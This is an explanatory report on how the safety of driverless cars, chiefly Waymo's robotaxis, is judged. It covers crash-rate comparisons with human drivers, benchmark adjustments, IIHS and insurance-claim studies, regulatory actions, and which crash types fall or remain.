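# Crash statistics and recurring failures as evidence that self-driving cars are safe

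## Driverless cars and two ways of judging their safety

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, runs the largest service in the United States. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, gives this history in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

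By late 2026, the evidence about how well driverless cars drive was mixed. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Yet *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo also issued two federal safety recalls for its whole fleet. The ban and the recalls were responses to repeated faults, most of which had hurt no one.

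*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas that month, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Up to June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles without a human driver, with or without a passenger. All of them were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so Waymo's published safety comparison does not yet include its newer cities. In California alone, Waymo was already providing more than a million rides a month by September 2025, according to a background paper for the California State Assembly. Even so, for 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted only about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with about 222 billion miles by human drivers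 in the same places, or roughly one Waymo mile for every 4,400 human-driven miles.

### What makes a car driverless

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no automation, and the levels above it depend on what the human still has to do. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both together. With either, a person is still driving and must watch the road and be ready to correct the system at any moment. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both sold to consumers, are Level 2 systems. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions, while a person sits ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also does all the driving in some conditions,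 but nobody has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists.

SAE uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, meaning hardware and software that together can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. Level 3 cars are very rare and robotaxis are Level 4, so in the argument over robotaxis an ADS is a system that does all the driving, within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. It differs most clearly from driver assistance when something breaks. The driver of a Level 2 car has to deal with the failure, whereas a Level 4 system has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition by itself, which may mean pulling off the road or just stopping in the lane. A Level 2 car's crash record reflects a person and a machine working together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed, a problem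 that doesn't arise with a robotaxi because it has no driver.

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and situations in which the system's makers designed it to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a system for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on well-marked roads with no construction. Real domains are much wider and grow over time. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved.

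A crash rate applies only to the conditions in which the cars were driven. Waymo's comparison uses human driving on surface streets and excludes freeways, so it cannot show how well the cars drive on freeways, where the DMV's November order applies.

An ADS can also meet a situation inside its domain that it cannot manage. Operators therefore provide remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives the vehicle information or advice. In one SAE example, a car comes upon unannounced roadworks and requests help. The remote assistant draws a new path around them, and the ADS drives it. In another, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and clears the car to go on. The assistant never steers or brakes. SAE classes doing so from a distance as remote driving, which it does not count as automation.

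The people who assist driverless cars remotely are part of the system being judged, and they make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a loading school bus was not showing active signals. The car then drove past the bus.

### Totals and patterns

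An aggregate statistic is one figure that pools all of a fleet's driving. The usual form is incidents per million miles (IPMM), which is the number of crashes of a given severity divided by the number of miles driven, in millions. A fleet with 20 injury crashes in 50 million miles has a rate of 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. Judging whether that rate is safe requires a human benchmark, the crash rate expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. If the benchmark is 2.0, the fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

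A failure pattern is the same faulty behaviour recurring in a recognisable kind of situation, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Identifying one doesn't require a denominator such as miles driven. Three cars driving into three closed construction zones may be enough.

Human drivers also have recurring failures. A woman might drive for twenty years without a crash, yet roll through the same stop sign every morning on her way to work. Her insurer would see a clean record, while people who cross at that corner would see a driver who ignores a stop sign, and both would be right. Her record is real evidence that she drives carefully nearly everywhere, but it gives no assurance that she will stop if a child steps off the kerb at that corner.

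Her habit affects only one corner, but a fleet's could affect many. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman points out that a fleet is many vehicles with in essence the same driver. If the software misreads a certain kind of sign, every car running it is liable to misread that sign wherever it appears. Shared software also makes the fault easier to correct, since one good update can fix thousands of cars, while human drivers' bad habits can't be corrected that way. Meanwhile, the fault may not change the crash rate at all, because running a stop sign adds nothing to the count unless it leads to a crash.

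### Two standards of "safe enough"

Engineers and regulators have a standard for each kind of evidence. Positive risk balance requires that an automated vehicle cause no more harm overall than comparable human driving. Some versions are stricter. For example, an industry white paper whose definitions appear in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls for lower risk than human driving, with fewer crashes on average. Every version compares totals for automated and human driving.

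Absence of unreasonable risk requires that no identifiable hazard remain at a level society would not accept. The same white paper defines "unreasonable" in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves much to judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), nevertheless describes this as the industry's standard definition of safety. UN News (2026) reported that new international rules also require manufacturers to show that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

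A vehicle can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose two fleets each drive 100 million miles in places where human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes.

- Fleet A has 30 injury crashes. Its cars also drive over railway crossings while the warning lights are flashing, and they do it again and again. No train has hit one yet. The fleet has a positive risk balance by a wide margin, and it carries a hazard that anyone can name and hardly anyone would accept.
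- Fleet B has 130 injury crashes with nothing in common. The cars brake a little late here and misjudge a gap there, and investigators who go through the reports find no fault that they could describe and order someone to fix. No identifiable hazard stands out, and the streets are more dangerous than before.

Koopman's example of the second kind is a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Such drivers miss subtle cues and rely too much on quick reactions. The cars may have no specific design fault to correct, but replacing all the other drivers with them could make the roads much worse.

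Whether Fleet B poses an unreasonable risk depends on whether a regulator applies that standard hazard by hazard or to the vehicle as a whole. If the regulator applies it to the whole vehicle, a crash rate above the human one could itself be an unreasonable risk, and Fleet B would fail both standards. Some rules offer support for this reading. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk while taking human driving performance as the baseline. Koopman responds that, in practice, a recall starts from a specific behaviour or malfunction and a specific remedy. Regulators do not tend to recall a model merely because it crashes more than others for no identifiable reason. Changing how the standard is applied does not help Fleet A in the same way.

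Waymo's safety team accepts that both kinds of evidence are necessary. Favarò and colleagues say that deciding between total outcomes and behaviour in single events is a "false choice", and they list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new release. One compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark. Another covers obedience to the rules of the road, with target rates for the behaviours Waymo prioritises. In principle, Fleet A should not pass. But the team did not publish the pass marks, so readers cannot tell how many ignored crossings would be too many.

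### Who gathers the evidence and who can act on it

In California, the DMV decides whether a company may test driverless cars or put them into service, and within which operational design domain. The Public Utilities Commission separately approves the carrying of passengers. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a permit, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced tougher permit criteria, standards for remote operations staff and wider data reporting. The DMV imposed the freeway ban by changing Waymo's deployment permit. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo responded to the ban by pausing its freeway rides everywhere.

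Two federal bodies with easily confused names work nationwide. One, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates particular events, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to adopt them. It can investigate even when there has been no crash. Nobody was hit in the Austin school-bus case, but the NTSB still opened an investigation, with the school district and Waymo as parties.

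Federal law treats an automated driving system (ADS) as motor vehicle equipment. Its maker must keep it free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety or else recall it, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can enforce this requirement. A recall is the formal correction of a safety defect. For an ADS, it usually means new software, as when Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles under a recall in December 2025.

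NHTSA gets much of its crash information from reports that companies must file under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), or SGO. A company must report a crash on a public road if its ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. The deadline is five days if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car. Crashes with only property damage go into a monthly report if the likely cost exceeds $1,000, and in some cases below that amount, such as when the ADS vehicle hit another vehicle or an object. A car can count as involved without touching anything if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

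NHTSA says it collects the reports because they may reveal common patterns in crashes, or systematic problems that reflect a defect. The order leaves a gap because it covers only crashes. If a car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, its operator does not have to report it. NHTSA does consider incidents without a crash when it decides whether to open a defect investigation, but it has to learn of them another way. In Austin, the school district, whose buses carry cameras, reported them.

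The SGO also lacks the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, because it requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles. The California State Assembly's paper counts 927 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA over twelve months, but nobody can tell from that figure whether the cars drove well or badly. The operators have the missing mileage, along with the video and sensor records of each event. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but its competitors do not, and IIHS found that this makes it impossible to calculate the competitors' crash rates.

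## Crash and insurance rates compared with human drivers

Because Waymo publishes its driverless miles, researchers can calculate how often its cars crash and compare that rate with the human one. It is harder to ensure that both rates count the same kinds of crashes and cover similar roads. Operators report scrapes that a human driver would never mention, and a mile in a city centre is riskier than a mile on the outskirts.

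In 2025, researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere published the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist for studies comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the checklist recommends that crash counts and mileage cover the same driving, and that comparisons account for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain. Even an accurate per-mile crash rate can mislead if it is compared with the wrong benchmark.

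### How the comparison is built

Crash-rate comparisons depend on which crashes are counted. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human crash data come mostly from police reports, and few drivers would call the police over such a minor collision. Waymo therefore compares outcomes that usually appear in both sets of records: an injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. An injury counts whether the victim was in the Waymo car, in another vehicle or on foot.

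Towing is a misleading sign of crash severity because fleets send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reviewed the federal reports for all operators and found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle, compared with 159 in which it took the other party's. A comparison based on towing would therefore confuse the severity of crashes with the way a company retrieves its cars.

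Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles in the human rate can nearly double the apparent danger of a driverless fleet. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed in those 200 miles, so the rate is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Now suppose a driverless car covers 100 miles and hits somebody else's car. The operator records one crash in 100 miles. Compared with the human figure of 0.5, the driverless car looks twice as dangerous, although it did as well as either human.

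Police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An average fleet would appear 78% worse than average if an analyst compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers, so its "crashes" are strictly vehicles involved in crashes.

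Police data leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash and do not count properly parked cars as crashed vehicles. Waymo applies the same rules to its own fleet. Its crash rate therefore excludes a robotaxi that brakes oddly and causes two other drivers to collide but is not hit itself, even if Waymo had to report the event to NHTSA. The human benchmark would also exclude a driver who did the same.

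Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in state databases, restricted to the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, the rate human drivers would have on the fleet's mix of streets.

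The same reasoning applies to time of day, since crash rates are generally higher late at night. But Waymo cannot adjust for it, because the traffic estimates are annual averages with no breakdown by hour. The direction of any error depends on when the cars drive. A fleet that drives more at night than the public does would be compared with a benchmark that is too low, which would make its record look worse than it is.

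The last adjustment is for crashes not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives the true number, an increase of 47%. Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injury crashes. It makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, since there is no underreporting estimate for airbag crashes, although humans probably underreport those more than Waymo does. The 32% is a national figure, and some evidence suggests that reporting varies by location.

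In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 56.7 million rider-only miles and also broke the results down by crash type. Waymo has since kept updating the figures on its website.

### The sums to June 2026

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo reports a reduction of 82.12%, or 841 fewer crashes. Those figures imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance.

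Waymo reports that its cars had 94.82% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The category includes fatal crashes because the fleet has not yet driven enough to compare them separately.

Even if the cars' underlying risk stayed the same, the number of crashes would vary by chance from one stretch of 271 million miles to the next. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for such counts. For an observed count *k*, the lower end of an exact 95% interval is the average at which *k* or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which *k* or fewer would.

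The interval for the 183 injury crashes is about 157 to 212, a reduction of 79% to 85% from the 1,024 expected. The interval for the 3 serious-injury crashes is 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of 85% to 99%. Luck alone is a poor explanation for either result, but the "95%" reduction in serious-injury crashes is far less exact than it sounds, since two more crashes would have made it 91%. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report before publication, so one late report can matter when the total is three.

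The figures for individual cities rest on even less data. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the company's charts show a 100% reduction in each. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same mileage, so zero is good evidence of a real difference. Atlanta's zero is weaker evidence because human drivers would have had only about 1.9 there, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

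The number of crashes in Waymo's own fleet limits how precisely its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers, while the billions of human miles add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Waymo explains this with a school analogy, in response to the objection people sometimes make that its mileage is too small a fraction of human mileage to support any comparison. If 10 of the 20 pupils in a class fail an exam that 30% of pupils generally fail, the small size of the class leaves doubt about whether it is really worse. Comparing the class with 100,000 pupils instead of 1,000 barely changes that doubt.

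None of these intervals allows for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The San Francisco benchmark matters even more, because the area accounts for 30% of the fleet's miles but about 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix.

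Another criticism is that the benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and reckless drivers, who are easy to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect the roads as they are, and that a sober benchmark would require knowing how many miles sober drivers cover, which nobody knows. Drunk driving alone cannot explain the 82% gap, which would disappear only if drunk drivers accounted for roughly four-fifths of human injury crashes. The criticism is stronger if the standard is a driver who is always sober and attentive. Such a driver would avoid many ordinary crashes, but no one has a crash rate for drivers like that.

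### The IIHS study

Waymo's employees wrote its safety papers, so it matters whether researchers outside the company get similar results. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed from the driverless data the crashes that a human driver would not have reported, instead of correcting the human data for unreported crashes.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates; for example, General Motors and Cruise had both filed reports on Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that did not happen on a public road, those in which the automation was not engaged, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two reports with incomplete narratives, which left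 736 incidents.

The three researchers read the operator's written account of each of these crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where that failed. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, for a total of 159. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving about 50 million miles with no human driver aboard.

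Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68% fewer (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes known to have caused an injury, the reduction was 81%, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers read those accounts. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate, but if they had counted only the 25 they felt sure about, it would have been 88% lower. The first comparison would clearly be unfair, because it would include trivial bumps for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. The federal reports also provide some evidence that the researchers judged well, since they mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest.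 Because the police apparently took no part in most of the "maybes", counting all of them probably makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 4% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate in Austin would have been almost 50% lower than the human rate.

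To decide how far to trust a small record like Austin's, insurers estimate a city's risk as a weighted average of its own record and the combined record of all the cities. The city's own weight is *Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of driving it has seen and *K* is larger when more of the variation in the figures comes from chance rather than real differences between cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fitted a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The cities' own weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so an insurer using them would base more than half of its estimate for any city on the combined record.

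San Francisco's weaker result may reflect the benchmark more than the cars. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly within San Francisco. The study's human injury-crash rate for the area is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark.

After correcting for unreported crashes, the IIHS method gives nearly the same rates as Waymo's method in Phoenix (1.96 against 1.95) and Los Angeles (2.54 against 2.49). Its rates are still lower than Waymo's in San Francisco (1.87 against 6.71) and Austin (2.09 against 3.25). The remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography, including the extra weight that Waymo gives to the streets its cars use most.

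Waymo's choice makes more sense for a fleet that works in a dense city centre, but it also makes Waymo's advantage look larger. If the corrected IIHS rates replaced Waymo's benchmarks in those four cities, expected injury crashes over 271.3 million miles would fall from 1,024 to about 604. Waymo's 183 would still be about 70% lower, though the size of the advantage depends heavily on San Francisco's benchmark.

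### Insurance claims

A third approach uses claims that victims make against a driver's liability insurance for car damage or injuries, rather than police reports or operators' crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare the fleet's claims with those of human drivers, using a benchmark matched by zip code. Jang reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than for the general driving population, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

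Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have older ones without features such as automatic emergency braking. To account for this, the study also includes a second benchmark limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's claims were 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injury than that group's. The newer human-driven cars did better than the general population, but by far too little to explain Waymo's lead.

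The injury figure also rests on a small count, two claims in 25.3 million miles. The exact interval for that count is 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 71% to 99%. An earlier version of the study, covering 3.8 million miles, found no injury claims, and Waymo still describes this as having "completely eliminated" them.

The police-based comparisons include every crash a car was in, whoever caused it, so if another driver hits a Waymo car waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo. A liability claim usually means that somebody thinks the insured car was to blame, so claims are a closer measure of how well a car drives, although people also make weak claims and sometimes don't make one when they could.

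The table compares the three designs. The ranges for the IIHS study are the published ones. The others are exact Poisson intervals around the fleet's count, which do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Study and outcome | Miles (millions) | Waymo's count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
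| Waymo: airbag in any vehicle | 271.3 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crash | 50.0 | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: nonfatal injury | 50.0 | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Swiss Re: property-damage claim | 25.3 | 9 | 75 | 88% | 77–95% |
| Swiss Re: bodily-injury claim | 25.3 | 2 | 25 | 92% | 71–99% |

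The agreement among the three studies is impressive because their methods have different weaknesses. For example, a mistake in the 32% correction cannot affect the IIHS result, and a misjudged crash narrative cannot affect the insurance claims. But the studies are not fully independent. They cover overlapping miles in the same few cities, Waymo employees co-wrote the Swiss Re study, and two of the three IIHS researchers helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff.

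The mileage comes from Waymo itself, and overstating it would lower every rate in the table. However, if Waymo's cars actually crashed as often as human drivers, the company would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. Hiding crashes would also be risky, because injury crashes usually involve other people and NHTSA can fine a company that fails to report one. Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, along with its mileage by area, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

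### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who can get hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. Some of the reduction in injuries must therefore come from the absence of people rather than from better driving.

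Using crashes from all driverless operators, Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Somebody was hurt in 65.6% of the human crashes in the comparison and 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with people in them, the figure was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. The estimate rests on only 80 crashes of occupied cars, and those cars were on paid trips, which may differ from empty trips in route, speed and time of day.

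This 42% should not be subtracted from the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Jang measured how often a crash hurts someone once it has happened, and most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. The IIHS data give a rough idea of the effect on the rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 21 caused an injury or were of unknown severity. If that share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the number would have been about 29, and the reduction compared with human drivers, counted the same way, would have been about 66% instead of 75%.

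Waymo's best reply is that its fleet had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries. The number of people in the car cannot explain this reduction, because the airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figure for human drivers has no correction for unreported crashes, so the true reduction may be larger.

The insurance claims are also less affected by the problem. Drivers do not claim against their own liability cover, so removing the driver does not in itself remove any claims. But an empty car has no passengers who might claim.

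### Fleets that publish no mileage

No other driverless operator has a record that outsiders can examine in this way. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of Cruise cars in driverless operation and 64 of Waymo cars. For Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, they found 10, including those with a human supervisor. Without the number of miles driven, nobody can tell from these counts whether Cruise drove better or worse than Waymo, or how Zoox compares with human drivers.

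*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) calculated crash rates using the mileage that companies had reported to the California Public Utilities Commission. At that point Waymo had driven about one million driverless miles under its pilot permit, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million in all. In San Francisco, Cruise had more crashes per million miles than Waymo. The study also compared the companies with human Uber drivers, arguably the fairest benchmark for a robotaxi. Waymo says it cannot use a ride-hail benchmark for the range of outcomes it studies because no public data on ride-hail crashes and mileage cover them.

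Tesla's long-running safety report covers cars using its Level 2 driver-assistance system, so its figures describe a human and a machine driving together rather than a car driving itself. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures, because police records do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash and NHTSA's data contain no mileage. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that researchers therefore have to rely on whatever rates a manufacturer chooses to release.

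National crash rates are a poor benchmark for such figures, for three reasons given in the same note. Drivers tend to use these systems on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The average car on the road is also older than the average Tesla. Finally, a manufacturer may count only severe crashes, while the national figure includes minor ones. Each difference can make the assisted cars look safer than they are. Waymo's method tries to remove the differences in where people drive and what counts as a crash.

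Tesla also reports its results in miles per crash, a unit that the RAVE checklist advises against. The checklist's example, which Waymo quotes, compares two systems. One averages 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, so they appear to have improved equally, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

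## Which kinds of crash fall and which remain

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average that combines crashes where the car failed at something, such as running off the road, with crashes where it may have done nothing wrong, such as being hit from behind while stopped at a red light. Sorting the crashes by type is a first step towards finding recurring failures. If a fleet judged gaps in oncoming traffic badly, for example, its turning crashes should have fallen less than the rest.

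### Waymo's injury crashes by type

The table covers Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles, regardless of fault. The types listed account for 167 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes and 989 of the 1,024 expected from human drivers. "Lateral" crashes are mostly sideswipes. Secondary crashes result from an earlier collision between other road users.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction |
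|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

Intersection crashes account for almost half of the total reduction. Those that set off an airbag fell almost as far as intersection crashes overall, from 241 expected to 12, so empty cars cannot explain the fall. Waymo's cars must also be avoiding many crashes that other drivers would have started, because they had 4% of the usual number of intersection crashes. If one of the two drivers is to blame in a typical intersection crash, a driver who never caused one would still have about half the usual number, because other people would still run red lights. Waymo also reconstructed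 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

A careful driver has much less control over front-to-rear crashes. Someone waiting at a red light cannot do much about an inattentive driver behind them. Waymo's benchmark counts both the striking car and the struck car in each of these crashes. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes than human drivers, close to the roughly 50% reduction expected of a fleet that never ran into anyone but got hit from behind as often as everybody else.

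This is why front-to-rear crashes now make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, even though Waymo's cars have about half as many of them per mile as human drivers would. The other common types have nearly disappeared. Secondary crashes, which also tend to begin with someone else's mistake, have fallen less than most types too.

The Understanding AI newsletter article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a sign or light in 24 of these, moving in 13, yielding to somebody in 6, and picking up or dropping off a passenger in 4.

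Airbag data show the same pattern. When a human-driven car is in a crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle, its own airbags deploy about two-thirds of the time. For Waymo's cars, the figure is only about a sixth. When one car hits another from behind, airbags may deploy in the striking car but often don't in the car it hits.

The evidence is least clear for head-on crashes. Waymo's cars had 9 in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The count also doesn't show which vehicle crossed into the other's lane.

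### The mix of crashes across operators

No other operator publishes the mileage needed for a table like Waymo's, so Jang looked at what share of crashes each type makes up, which can be calculated without mileage. By Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of Waymo's own, a ratio of about 0.2. A ratio below 1 means that a type makes up a smaller share of the automated fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

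Jang collected all the companies' SGO crash reports and removed duplicates and ineligible incidents, which left 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. The data on human drivers' crashes came from the Crash Report Sampling System, a nationally representative federal sample of crashes reported to police. That sample ends in 2024, so the comparison uses only the 828 SGO crashes from 2021 to 2024. The main results cover the 576 of those in which the car had no driver aboard. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned each crash a federal crash type based on the operator's account.

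The mix of crash types depends on which minor crashes a researcher leaves out, so Jang set the cutoff in five ways. Three kept crashes with a recorded injury that was at least minor, an airbag deployment, or a tow, and differed in whether they counted tows of any vehicle, of the other party's vehicle only, or not at all. The other two had the model apply a reasonable-person test like the one in the IIHS study, with and without the doubtful cases. A sixth comparison reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive. Jang ran all six under two definitions of "driverless" and accepted a difference only if it appeared in all twelve results.

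Two differences passed, one for turn-across-path crashes and one for single-vehicle crashes. In a turn-across-path crash, a vehicle turns across another's path, typically left in front of oncoming traffic. These crashes' share of automated vehicles' crashes was between 0.23 and 0.46 times their share of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Both ranges were lower under the stricter definition of driverless.

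Other differences disappeared on closer examination. Reversing crashes looked ten times as prominent among automated vehicles when any tow counted as a sign of severity, but none remained when only tows of the other party's vehicle counted.

The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. When Jang checked the model against the coded fields in the federal reports, the model had identified all 59 single-vehicle crashes but had also wrongly counted a few others as single-vehicle. Correcting that error would make the automated vehicles' share even smaller.

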